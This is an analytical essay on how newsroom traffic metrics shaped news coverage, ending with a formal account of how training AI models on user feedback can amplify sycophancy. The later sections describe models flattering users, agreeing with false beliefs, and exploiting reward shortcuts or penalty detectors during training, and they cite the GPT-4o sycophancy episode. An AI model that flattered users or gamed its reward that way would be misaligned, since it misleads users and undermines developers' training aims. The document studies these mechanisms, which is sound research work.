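Her test case is a post that BuzzFeed published in July 2013, after the Egyptian military removed President Mohamed Morsi. It told the story in 404 words and animated clips from the dinosaur film *Jurassic Park*, using a hatching egg to represent the new constitution. Other journalists were outraged, although the choice of subject was blameless. The post covered important foreign news, in a format that might have attracted people who would otherwise have read nothing about it. L. V. Anderson (2013), in *Is This the Worst Thing BuzzFeed's Ever Done?*, saw nothing wrong with pictures of baby animals but objected to treating a crisis that had killed hundreds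 of people the same way.

The reaction shows that form alone can break journalistic standards, but it is weaker evidence about traffic data. Petre is probably right that BuzzFeed designed the post for clicks, but she cites no figures that prompted it. One of Anderson's sharpest complaints, that the clips portrayed Egyptians as dangerous animals, is about what the post said. The format had changed the content, as a chatbot's flattering tone can change what a user believes. Publishing a story at 9 p.m. doesn't change what the story says. A more modest line might still hold, with data settling only the choices of form that don't affect meaning, but an editor would have to judge which choices those are.

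### Five ways of accepting the numbers

Early studies of web newsrooms found hostility to traffic data, but studies from later in the 2010s found growing acceptance. Christin and Petre (2020) explain the change in *Making Peace with Metrics*, using their fieldwork and trade reports up to 2020. They borrow an idea from the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who studied how people fit money into relationships where it seems out of place. For instance, a ribbon and a nicely written envelope can mark cash as a gift rather than a bribe. Christin and Petre identify five strategies that similarly made traffic figures respectable. Some changed what newsrooms published, while others mainly changed how people felt about the numbers.

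One strategy was to separate good metrics from bad. Journalists called page views "dumb" but said retweets from prestigious journalists elsewhere meant a lot. This did little to give readers more influence, since a reporter who wants colleagues' retweets is still writing for colleagues, as many did in the print era. A better metric can still correct a false impression. Roxane Gay's article in *The Guardian* about the theft of celebrities' nude pictures drew hundreds of thousands of page views. According to *Ophan*, a Journalism.co.uk article about the paper's analytics tool of that name, attention time showed that many of these visitors left very quickly, most likely because they were looking for the pictures. That gave editors less reason to order similar articles, but Moran, who told the story, didn't describe any decision that changed as a result.

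Editors also held up as examples stories that were both serious and popular. At a New York web magazine, a managing editor praised a 10,000-word essay that had drawn huge traffic because readers were "really interested". The magazine's advice column was enormously popular too, but the home page editor would not give it the top position because nobody needed it to become an informed citizen. High traffic counted as evidence of value only when the editors already saw value in the story. The *Times* editor did much the same thing when he called a reporter into his office to admire the figures for her series on the war in Afghanistan. Using the data this way made it easier to accept and did not change editorial decisions.

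Richer organizations built their own tools. *The Guardian* introduced Ophan in 2012, and the *Times* later built Stela. Christin and Petre consider the difference between these tools and commercial products largely symbolic, because they all displayed much the same figures. *The Guardian* stressed that everyone on the Ophan team had an editorial background, and the *Times* gave Stela its own typeface.

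But both tools had practical effects. The *Times* opened Stela to its whole newsroom in September 2015. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is trying to narrow the distance between reporters* (2016) reports that it had 1,300 monthly users by the following July, about as many people as worked in the news operation, though some users came from marketing. Stela's developers wanted to help staff with headlines and promotion, which were clean uses. By then they were also pleased that editors could use readers' comments and interest to decide on follow-up stories, although *Times* reporters had told Petre that metrics should not influence decisions about what to cover.

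Data from Ophan showed that a large part of *The Guardian*'s output had hardly any readers. Digiday's *Publishers are growing audiences by producing less content* reports that the paper then published a third fewer articles each week, and its traffic grew. Brien could truthfully say that data rarely influenced an individual article, even though the paper had used data to decide how many articles to publish.

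A fourth strategy was to describe traffic as democratic feedback, a sign of what the public wants to know. The *Innovation Report* of 2014 made a version of this argument, proposing that *Times* journalists work with the business staff who studied readers because both groups served the same people. The argument may have helped persuade the *Times* to open the data to reporters a year later. Unlike a fair vote, however, traffic counts heavy readers hundreds of times and leaves out people the newspaper has never reached, which limits its use as a guide to what to publish.

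Owners can also use the argument. In February 2026 *The Washington Post* cut more than 300 jobs, about 30% of its staff. *Washington Post chief executive reigns after hundreds fired* (Winston, 2026) quotes the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, who said that readers provide a roadmap to success: "The data tells us what is valuable and where to focus." According to OPB's *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (2026), the paper closed its books section and drastically shrank its international desk, and its editor said the decisions did not reflect the quality of the work. The paper also declined to confirm basic data about its subscriptions, so readers had no way to check the instruction they had supposedly given.

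The remaining strategy was to let popular material pay for serious work. In January 2012 A. J. Daulerio, then editor of Gawker.com, announced that for two weeks a different writer each day would publish whatever might attract the most visitors, so that the others could work on more substantial stories. He called this "traffic-whoring duty" and banned photo galleries, pornography and racist posts. Newspapers had long done the same. The *Times* started its home and living sections in the 1970s to bring in advertising, and according to a 2017 internal report, they helped pay for investigations and foreign correspondents.

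Subsidy openly changes what a newsroom publishes. Unlike the other strategies, it doesn't depend on traffic being a sign of quality, but it does require a promise about where the money or time will go. A publisher could just as easily keep the popular sections and spend the proceeds on something else.

### Deadspin and LaPlace

Christin and Petre call it "overspelling" when managers openly state the link between traffic and money and reward traffic for its own sake, without claiming that it supports good journalism. Their two examples ended with most of the journalists gone.

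In 2019 the private equity firm Great Hill Partners bought the former Gawker group, which included the sports site Deadspin, renamed it G/O Media, and appointed Jim Spanfeller as chief executive. In *The Adults in the Room*, the essay she published when she resigned as Deadspin's editor, Megan Greenwell writes that Spanfeller told editors at their first meeting to double their page views, and that several weeks later he expected them to quadruple them. Management also wanted Deadspin to concentrate on sports, although the site covered politics and culture too.

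That October, a few months after Greenwell left, management sent a memo telling staff to write only about sports and closely related subjects. It then fired the acting editor, Barry Petchesky, for refusing to comply, as Axios' *Deadspin is dead after refusing to "stick to sports"* (2019) reports. Resignations began two days after the memo, and by the end of the week the whole staff of about 20 had quit, according to WMOT's *After days of resignations, the last of the Deadspin staff has quit* (2019).

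Both sides said the traffic figures supported them. Spanfeller claimed that 24 of the 25 most popular stories in the previous month were purely about sports, which several recent editors said was untrue. Greenwell had written that posts in the non-sports section outperformed those on the main site by slightly more than two to one. Both claims could be correct, because a site with far more sports posts can fill its top 25 with them even if the average sports post does worse. The staff believed that the data agreed with their judgment and that management was overruling both.

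Overspelling is therefore an incomplete explanation. Gawker's old bonus scheme had linked traffic to money in much more detail, and its writers stayed. Christin and Petre answer that Gawker's editors had always explained traffic in terms journalists could respect, while Spanfeller's team made virtually no effort to do so. But Denton had also let writers choose their subjects. Spanfeller's managers did not, and their memo would still have told writers to drop politics even if it had been more tactful.

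Deadspin's traffic fell sharply after the walkout. G/O Media sold the site to a Maltese company in 2024, and it became a referral site for online casinos, as Greenwell recounts in Talking Points Memo's *Private Equity Killed Media*.

LaPlace, the Paris site in Christin's study, declined more slowly. A larger media group had bought it in 2011 and kept asking for more traffic. In December 2012 its top editors, who had founded the site, emailed the staff about "the battle for the audience". In a second message, they announced that they would evaluate writers on traffic and that "the machine" would send each writer a monthly summary of their articles and the site's visitor figures. The staff replied jointly that they wanted to join the battle and had ideas for raising traffic, but they refused numerical targets, asked management not to send the individual emails, and wanted to hear its editorial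 goals in qualitative terms. They followed their own traffic closely but did not want managers to judge them by it.

Most of them eventually left. LaPlace had fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 and four in 2018, and over time it became a section of its parent company's website. The dispute was probably one cause among several. That count begins more than a year after the emails, and the editors' own message described a commercial crisis across the media. Both newsrooms also had new owners who wanted rapid growth and who can drive journalists away in many ways. Christin and Petre write in their conclusion that overspelling coincided with the two collapses, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

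In the United States, some journalists won similar limits through their unions. McClatchy, which owns *The Sacramento Bee*, proposed tying reporters' raises to clicks, then dropped the idea after the union asked the public for support. According to the Pacific Media Workers Guild's *Sacramento Bee Guild, McClatchy reach tentative agreement*, the resulting deal acknowledges that page views play a role in newsroom decisions but sets no make-or-break targets. The NewsGuild reports a settlement that prevents McClatchy from imposing page-view quotas unilaterally at the *Idaho Statesman*. The Fine Print's *Unions Target Newsroom Metrics and Quotas* reports that *Sports Illustrated*'s union ratified the first contract to forbid the use of traffic figures in disciplining journalists. These unions were fighting over what managers could do to journalists because of traffic, and no longer over whether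 anyone should look at it.

### Learning from readers or giving way to them

In accepting traffic data, journalists may have learned something about the public, or they may have slowly given up standards they had once defended. Gans recorded print-era journalists guessing wrongly about their audience, which supports the first interpretation. A newsroom that replaces bad guesses with data has improved, even if its staff had vowed never to look at it.

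*Times 'fewer, better stories' strategy leads to run of audience growth* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an audit of the news desk at *The Times* of London, which found that a quarter of the stories had fewer than 2,000 readers each. Many reported a single fact that people could get anywhere. The paper largely stopped publishing these and went from more than 200 stories a day to about 150 without cutting staff, so reporters could spend longer on original work. It later had three record months for audience. It also kept up its campaigns, including one against sewage in British waterways, regardless of their traffic. Changes to the paper's web address, search visibility and social media work may account for some of the growth, but the audit did identify stories that few editors would have defended for their quality. The Reuters Institute studied several publishers that had cut back their output, including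 *The Guardian*, and concluded that journalistic vision guided them as much as financial pressure did.

Other observations fit better with journalists giving in than with their being persuaded. At the *New York Times*, limits on using the data loosened until even story ideas could come from Stela. Some newsrooms adopted measures closer to journalists' own aims, such as whether laws changed after a story, but these were mainly nonprofits that didn't depend on traffic for income. Acceptance also grew during a revenue crisis, when journalists could lose their jobs for refusing to look at the figures, so it is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. Even the shift to fewer stories has a commercial explanation. Tobitt (2026), in *Hearst starts with 'why' as journalists asked to produce fewer articles*, reports that numerous large publishers are making this shift as Google's AI changes send them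 less traffic.

Staff departures complicate both accounts. When the strongest objectors leave, as they did at Deadspin and LaPlace, a newsroom can become more accepting of traffic data even if no one has changed their mind. A researcher who interviews the remaining staff will hear fewer complaints and may mistake this for a change of attitude.

The coverage that newsrooms cut is therefore better evidence than journalists' statements. Citing data about their readers, *The Times* of London dropped minor stories that its competitors also had, and *The Washington Post* dropped book reviews and much of its foreign reporting. The cuts at *The Times* look like learning, because the paper removed duplication and kept its unpopular campaigns. The cuts at the *Post* are harder to see that way, because its editor said they had nothing to do with the quality of the work.

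## Whether clicks changed the news: statistical studies and experiments

The most-read story on a news site is often near the top of the home page. An editor may have put it there because readers were clicking on it, or its position may be attracting the clicks. It may also be an important story that editors and readers would have chosen anyway. Fieldwork could not measure the overall effect of traffic data on the news.

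Researchers have tried to separate cause from effect in two ways. Some follow stories over time to see whether popularity comes before a change in placement. This helps to show which came first, but a story's importance could still explain both its clicks and its placement. A prime minister's resignation would attract clicks at nine o'clock and still lead the page at ten, even if the editor never looked at the traffic. Other researchers use changes in clicks that are unrelated to a story's importance, either created in an experiment or caused by chance events such as bad weather.

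### What editors feature and what readers choose

Clicks would have little effect on the news if editors and readers wanted the same stories. Pablo Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein, who study online journalism, call the difference between editors' and readers' preferences the "news gap". To measure it, researchers calculate what share of a site's most prominently displayed stories are about public affairs, such as politics, and what share of its most clicked stories are. The gap is the difference between the two. *On Metrics-Driven Homepages* (Zamith, 2016) reviews the measurements. Boczkowski and Limor Peer found gaps of 13% to 51% at four American news organizations, with journalists favoring public affairs more than readers did. Boczkowski, Mitchelstein and Martin Walter found gaps of 8.7% to 30.3% at nine publications in Latin America and Western Europe.

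Comparing stories by subject can miss disagreement between editors and readers, who may both choose political stories but not the same ones. Zamith therefore matched individual stories on the sites of 14 large American newspapers. At the median site, about a third of the stories that editors put in the five most prominent positions reached the list of the five most viewed. The share ranged from 12% at *The Salt Lake Tribune* to 55% at the *Star Tribune* in Minneapolis. Turnover explains some of this mismatch. If a site changes its top stories faster than its most-viewed list changes, many top stories can't get onto the list, even if readers like them.

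The gap shows that editors were not simply copying readers' choices, but the data may still have influenced them. Without it, they might have featured even more public affairs stories.

### Three studies of the home page

Lee, Lewis and Powers followed the websites of three New York news organizations for two weeks. They estimated how a story's clicks related to its later placement, and how its placement related to its later clicks. Clicks predicted later placement, more strongly as the day went on. Placement had no overall effect on later clicks, which is odd, since a story at the top of the page presumably gets more readers. Those readers may arrive before the next measurement.

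Zamith reports that, on average, a story that rose one place in popularity fell by 0.15 of a place in prominence. The effect was small and not in the direction that critics feared, though other researchers cite the study as evidence that clicks drive placement. Popularity had a positive effect at one site, none at another and a negative effect at the third. Editors can have a good reason to move a popular story down, since most of their regular readers may already have seen it.

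Bright and Nicholls (2014), in *The Life and Death of Political News*, asked how long stories stayed on the front page at all. They captured the front pages of the BBC, *The Daily Telegraph*, *The Guardian*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Mirror* every 15 minutes for six weeks, which gave them more than 40,000 articles. About 12% of these appeared on a most-read list at some point, typically after two hours. The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the rate at which stories of a given age disappear:

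removal rate at age t = baseline rate at age t × e^(βx)

Here x is 1 for a story on the most-read list and 0 for any other, so e^β is the removal rate of most-read stories divided by that of other stories. The estimated ratio was 0.74, so a most-read story was 26% less likely to leave the page at any given moment. If the removal rate didn't vary with age, a most-read story that would otherwise have lasted 15 hours, the sample average, would last about 20.

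The effect was clearest at the quality papers. At the tabloids, appearing on the most-read list slightly shortened a story's life. Bright and Nicholls had no firm explanation, but suggested that tabloid editors already chose stories with readers' tastes in mind, so they learned less from the figures. The effect differed very little between political and entertainment news.

Zamith used the same kind of model on the 14 American sites, recording them every 15 minutes over 61 days in late 2014, and concluded that clicks had a limited influence on placement. At six sites, fewer than a fifth of the top stories had become popular by the time editors moved them out of the top five. Zamith left these sites out of the remaining analysis because traffic could have influenced few placement decisions there. At seven of the other eight, popular stories were less likely to lose their place in the top five,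 from 22% less likely at *The Washington Post* to 62% less likely at *The Star-Ledger* in New Jersey. At the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*, they were 21% more likely to lose it.

The midpoint of those eight estimates is a reduction of about 30%, slightly more than Bright and Nicholls found. The two studies therefore differ less on the size of the effect than on how much it matters, because they tracked different parts of the page. Bright and Nicholls followed stories anywhere on the front page, where most had time to become popular and then stay. Zamith followed only the top five positions, which many stories left before readers had taken much notice of them. Traffic could have kept stories further down the page up for longer while having little effect on what editors put at the top.

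In a second test, Zamith measured the effect in ranks, as Lee and colleagues had. Three of the eight sites showed no effect from one hour to the next, and four showed a small negative one. At *The Oregonian*, a story that rose one place in popularity lost at most about a fifth of a place in prominence, so a climb from fifth to first would have lowered its prominence by less than one position. This is compatible with the finding on removal, since a popular story can slip slightly within the top five without leaving it.

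None of these studies can rule out that the importance of the stories explains the result. Editors keep big stories on the page and readers click on them, so popular stories would have a lower removal rate even in a newsroom without any traffic data. But if editors also remove popular stories because readers have already seen them, that would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the published one.

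### Separating clicks from importance

An experiment can hold a story constant and change only its traffic. *Beaten by Chartbeat?* (Lamot and Van Aelst, 2019) asked 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to rank five headlines by prominence as if they were running their outlet's website. One headline was either hard news, about young people's job prospects, or soft news, about a popular television show, and it came in a positive or a negative version. Some journalists saw a Chartbeat display showing that headline's traffic rising, some saw one showing it falling, and a control group saw no traffic data.

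The headline averaged 2.67 in the control group, 3.00 when its traffic was rising and 2.46 when it was falling, on a scale from 1 for the bottom position to 5 for the top. Almost all of the effect came from soft news. Rising traffic raised the television story's score from 1.64 to 2.52, while the unemployment story's score hardly changed. Journalists with decades of experience responded the same way as newer ones.

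Whether a story was hard or soft news mattered much more to its ranking than its traffic did. By the study's measure of effect size, the type of news accounted for about 33% of the variation in rankings that the other factors left unexplained, and traffic for about 6%. The abstract also describes traffic's effect as limited compared with that of negative news, but negativity accounted for about 7%, so the two effects were roughly equal.

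The claim that only soft news responds to traffic needs some caution. The study used one hard story and one soft one, and divided 136 people among 12 combinations of conditions. The difference between hard and soft news was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for journalists' experience and exposure to audience data. The participants also had nothing at stake, and some may have guessed what the Chartbeat display was for.

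A study of a large Indian newspaper found the opposite pattern. The marketing professor Pinar Yildirim, who wrote it with the economist Ananya Sen, described it in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. They tested whether clicks on the first article about a story affected how long the newspaper kept covering it. They used rain and ordinary power cuts as instruments, meaning events that change the number of clicks without changing the story's importance. More people read online when rain keeps them indoors, and fewer do when the power is off. About 700 additional clicks led to roughly three more days of coverage. The effect was statistically significant for hard news, such as politics and business, but not for entertainment and sports.

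This method depends on the weather affecting coverage only through clicks. Rain and power cuts could also delay reporters or disrupt the newsroom, although it's not obvious why that would prolong a story. If the assumption holds, the newspaper was giving some stories extra coverage because of the weather, since the additional clicks on a rainy day contain no information about how much people care about a particular story.

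The Belgian and Indian studies may differ because they examined different decisions. Click data may help a journalist who isn't sure where to place an item about a television show, but there is rarely much to report about the show the next day, whereas a political story can run for as long as an editor keeps assigning reporters to it. The contrast may also be weaker than it looks, since a significant result for hard news and an insignificant one for soft news don't prove that the two differ. Follow-up coverage also seems to respond to clicks elsewhere. Zamith cites a study of five Dutch newspapers by Kasper Welbers and colleagues, which found that most-viewed stories were more likely to receive follow-up reporting at three of them.

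Popularity outside a newspaper's own website can have a similar effect. In *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) collected about 70% of all tweets in French over a year, along with the online output of 200 news outlets. Their results cover the first four months, in which they identified 3,904 news events that appeared on Twitter before any outlet reported them. They counted the tweets about each event before the first article on it.

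Important events attract more tweets and more articles, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They combined how central the first person to tweet about the event was in the Twitter network with how busy Twitter was at that moment. Either might affect journalists directly, so the analysis controlled for each separately and relied only on their interaction. A 50% increase in early tweets raised the number of articles an outlet published about the event by 17% of the average. The effect was larger at outlets whose journalists were more active on Twitter, and at those with no paywall or a lenient one, which depend more on clicks.

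The extra coverage did not seem to attract more readers. Cagé and colleagues found no relation between an event's popularity on Twitter and the audience for articles about it, and concluded that outlets were overreacting to Twitter. This part of the evidence is weaker because they had to use Facebook shares to estimate readership. But their explanation is plausible, because journalists spend a lot of time on Twitter and its users are not typical of people who read news.

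In *Metrics in action*, Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) traced the subjects of more than 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 American outlets. They found that engagement with past posts affected what outlets covered later, but that the effect varied widely among outlets and subjects. The newsrooms Christin and Petre studied had varied in much the same way. A replication study, *How Social Media Metrics Shape News Production* (2026), has since revisited Mukerjee, Yang and Peng's work.

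### Paying journalists for clicks

The Flemish journalists only saw traffic data, but at Gawker the data also affected writers' pay. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on online news, describes several recent experiments that test the added effect of payment.

In one experiment, Igor Balbuzanov and colleagues worked with a Kenyan news outlet to compare paying writers per click with paying them per article. Writers paid per click produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and used less positive language in both headlines and articles. Their stories got more engagement. In another experiment, German journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they could earn money by attracting attention. A matching experiment with readers found that attention-grabbing headlines did attract attention,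 but that people learned less.

These journalists presumably already knew how to write a more clickable headline. Capozza and colleagues cite a large study of randomized headlines in which each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The payment gave journalists a reason to use what they knew. This fits the contrast between Gawker and *The New York Times*, and may help explain why the home-page studies found modest effects at traditional newspapers.

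### A human editor against an algorithm

In all these studies, a person still decided what to publish. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment in which software took over one of the decisions. From December 2017 to May 2018, a major German news site randomly showed one of two versions of its home page on each visit. A human editor chose the first three articles in both versions. The editor also chose the fourth article in one version, while in the other an algorithm chose it from the roughly 80 that editors had already placed on the page, picking from the category it predicted the visitor was most likely to click. For new visitors, the algorithm relied on what everyone else was reading. As people returned, it gave more weight to their own past clicks.

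In a simple comparison, the fourth position got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it than when the editor did. But when the researchers compared visits by the same person, the algorithm got about 4% more clicks. People who came only once don't affect the second comparison, and they were the people the algorithm had the least data on. The 4% is the paper's main result, but a publisher that let the algorithm fill the position for every visitor would have gotten a result closer to the 1.1% drop.

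The editor did better with people with up to about three earlier visits. The algorithm did better from around five visits, and for people with 50 visits its choice drew 18.5% more clicks than the editor's. Further history added little. When a coding error cut off new personal data for a week, the algorithm fell behind the editor again. It also did worse on days with surprising news, and with new visitors whose tastes were far from average. In the published version of the paper, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

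The experiment judged both sides by clicks, which were the algorithm's only goal. The site's editors also watched traffic closely, but an editor who put an important but dull article in fourth place would have scored worse. The editor also had to choose one article for all readers. Given these disadvantages, the editor's results look fairly good. An AI developer that graded its expert testers on how well they predicted the winners of A/B tests would put them at the same kind of disadvantage.

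The algorithm also had a narrow task, since it never chose the lead story or decided what reporters should cover. Even so, its recommendations reduced the range of subjects people read about, and this effect grew with more visits. The publisher could not have detected it from clicks alone.

### Attention and willingness to pay

A newspaper that sells subscriptions can compare what holds readers' attention with what they will pay for. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, made this comparison for polarizing articles at a leading European newspaper. They followed nearly 120,000 registered users for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They also used a language model to score every article for emotional, us-versus-them language, and fewer than 5% scored high.

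People who seek out polarizing articles may differ from those who don't, so the researchers relied on changes in what the newspaper published. They worked out which topics each person usually read, then looked at weeks when the newspaper happened to publish a larger share of polarizing articles on those topics. One additional click on a polarizing article raised the time a person spent on the site that week by about 12%, a barely statistically significant result, and had no detectable effect on subscriptions. People opened more articles, but there was no clear sign that they spent longer on each one or visited on more days.

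The second source of variation was a national election. Many of the newspaper's readers lived in a neighboring country with the same language and saw the same website, but could not vote. Yan and Miller compared them with readers at home and estimated that during the two weeks around the election, each additional click on a polarizing article reduced the chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points. The average weekly chance was 0.63%, so a typical reader's chance could not have fallen that far. The lower end of the uncertainty range, about 0.4 points, is more believable but still a large drop. An election can also affect subscriptions in other ways, for example by filling television and social media with free political coverage. Yan and Miller found no earlier decline among home readers that would suggest this, but could not rule it out.

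The result for ordinary weeks is more secure, and it means that a publisher relying on time spent would see polarizing articles succeed and might order more of them without gaining any subscribers. The finding doesn't extend to all political articles. Those whose language resembled that of left-leaning politicians reduced the time people spent on the site, and most of the other ideological categories had no clear effect.

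Measures of attention can also undervalue articles. In *What do news readers want?*, Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) studied individual browsing and subscription records from a large American metropolitan newspaper between 2020 and 2024. The paywall appeared at more or less random moments, and people had to subscribe to continue reading, so the researchers could estimate which kinds of coverage people would pay for. Measures based on reading time substantially underestimated the value of hard news on subjects such as local politics and public health. An editor who used reading time to decide what to cut could therefore cut coverage that subscribers were paying for.

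AI companies that sell subscriptions also have both kinds of signal, and the version of an assistant that lengthens conversations may not be the one people would pay to keep.

What readers pay is also an imperfect guide to the value of news. Martin and colleagues found that digital subscriptions did not cover staff costs even in the newspaper's highest-earning sections. They also point out that local reporting may have civic benefits beyond its readers. For example, clicks and subscriptions don't measure the benefit to residents who never open the newspaper when its reporters discover that the city's water is unsafe.

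## What theory predicts when user feedback is optimized

Training a model roughly follows a formula, so the effect of user feedback is easier to predict than the effect of clicks on the news, which depended on who was editing and how the newsroom paid its writers. The formula is greatly simplified, but it shows how a mild preference for flattery among users can produce a strong tendency to flatter in a model, and when it will not.

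### Two signals and a weight

Suppose a developer scores each answer with two signals. The main signal, m, stands for what the developer wants, such as accuracy. The user signal, u, predicts how users will react. The total reward is

r = m + w·u

where w is the weight on the user signal. Training raises the reward, but developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model keeps its general abilities and doesn't chase flaws in the reward. The standard penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Training then aims to maximize

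average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A small β makes movement cheap, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best solution is

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(d/β), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

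For example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer. The main signal scores candor one point higher. Users give a thumbs-up to 50% of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones, which are odds of 1 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If u is the logarithm of those odds, u is higher for flattery by log 1.5, or about 0.405. Flattery's total lead is therefore 0.405w − 1, and its share of answers after training is as follows.

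| Weight on user signal (w) | Flattery's share at β = 1 | Flattery's share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 36% | 8% |
| 3 | 55% | 70% |

In this example, optimization favors flattery once w exceeds about 2.5, the point where 0.405w equals 1. Stronger optimization does not move that threshold, but it makes flattery rarer below it and more common above it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar pattern for training with noisy rewards. Without a penalty, bad answers either disappear or take over completely, depending on which kind of answer the reward favors. With any penalty, their share settles in between, although it can come close to 100% if the penalty is very weak.

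The tipping point also depends on the main signal. If candor's lead in m fell from 1 to 0.5, flattery would start to gain at a weight of about 1.2, so a safe weight could become unsafe without anyone changing it. OpenAI believes that the changes in its failed GPT-4o update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A weight also means little by itself, because doubling the scale of u has the same effect as doubling w. The 0.3 weight that Meta's researchers put on hearts therefore can't be compared with the 3 in this example.

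An A/B test that counted thumbs ratings would not detect the loss of candor. At β = 1, raising w from 0 to 3 lifts the overall thumbs-up rate from 52.7% to 55.5%, so the more flattering model would win. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things.

The same arithmetic can favor users. Suppose the two answers are a needless lecture and a direct reply, and the developer's signal wrongly scores the lecture one point higher. A weight of 3 on the user signal would correct the developer's mistake. The two signals probably agree when one answer is clear and the other is muddled. Han and colleagues generally found that hearts aligned with helpfulness but conflicted with safety.

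### From raters' bias to a sycophantic model

The example simply assumed that the user signal favored flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward learned from people's comparisons will favor agreement, and what happens when a model trains on it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let s be the share of agreeing answers in the starting model. Because training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, the share changes by

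s(1 − s) × (A − C) / Z

where A is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, C is the average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the quantity here.) In the business-plan example with w = 3 and β = 1, A is 3.38, C is 2.72 and Z is 3.05. The change is 0.25 × 0.66 / 3.05, or about 5 percentage points, which takes flattery from 50% to 55%.

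The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

Under weak optimization, exp(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, so only the difference between the average rewards matters. If agreeing answers score higher on average, sycophancy grows. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring answers count for much more, and a few of them can reverse the result. Suppose agreement and correction start out equally likely, every agreeing answer scores 1, and 99% of corrections score 0 while the other 1% score 3. Agreement rises to 70% at β = 1 but falls to 3% at β = 0.25, because stronger optimization heavily favors the rare corrections that score 3. A rare and very popular kind of flattery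 could have the opposite effect. Weight and strength therefore have separate effects only when the answers on each side have similar scores, and a developer can't safely predict the result of heavy training from a lightly trained version.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' reward scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. The average reward gap between agreement and correction therefore equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, across pairs that contain one answer of each kind. If raters chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap would be 0.405.

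Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimization would reduce sycophancy. If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the argument holds only if the bias is large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

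Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. It is worth testing because it would count against user feedback in particular. Users nearly always judge answers to their own questions, whereas a developer can ask paid raters to judge answers to someone else's.

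### How often real reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the gap in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a suggested answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then compared the two sets' average scores.

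The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less likely to favor agreement. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, and whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the size of the score gaps as well as how often each kind of answer scores higher.

The researchers also checked whether the gap predicted behavior. They had a different model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method is called best-of-N, and a larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on prompts where it had favored correction. These opposite effects from the same procedure are good evidence for the mechanism. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more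 sycophantic than its starting point, but that comparison can't isolate the reward gap as the cause.

The estimate of 30% to 40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instructions to support the user may have produced a warmer style as well as more agreement, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some questions were also poor tests of accuracy, such as one that asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue. The reward models used by big developers are larger and trained on private data, so they may have a different bias.

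The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is β × log(A/C), or zero if C is larger. In the business-plan example with w = 3, it is 0.216, exactly flattery's lead. But this penalty only returns flattery to its starting rate of 50%, while training on the main signal alone would have cut it to 27%. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at a belief, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty disturbs the rest of the training least, but they did not train a model with it.

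### What the training formula leaves out

The formula describes an ideal solution. Real training stops early, learns from a limited number of comparisons, and adjusts a model that may be unable to represent that solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the model can't represent it, a small β can drive the model toward a handful of high-scoring outputs, losing the variety the penalty was supposed to protect.

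*ARMOR* (2026) also found in experiments that a standard KL penalty was not enough to keep long training runs both stable and improving. The model could concentrate on shortcuts that the starting model already used and incur only a small penalty. If the starting model used a shortcut a tenth of the time, the penalty for always using it could be as low as β × log 10, or 2.3β. If the starting model used it once in a million answers, the penalty would be at least 13.8β. The experiments concerned reasoning rather than flattery, but starting models do sometimes flatter, so the penalty may only weakly discourage flattery too.

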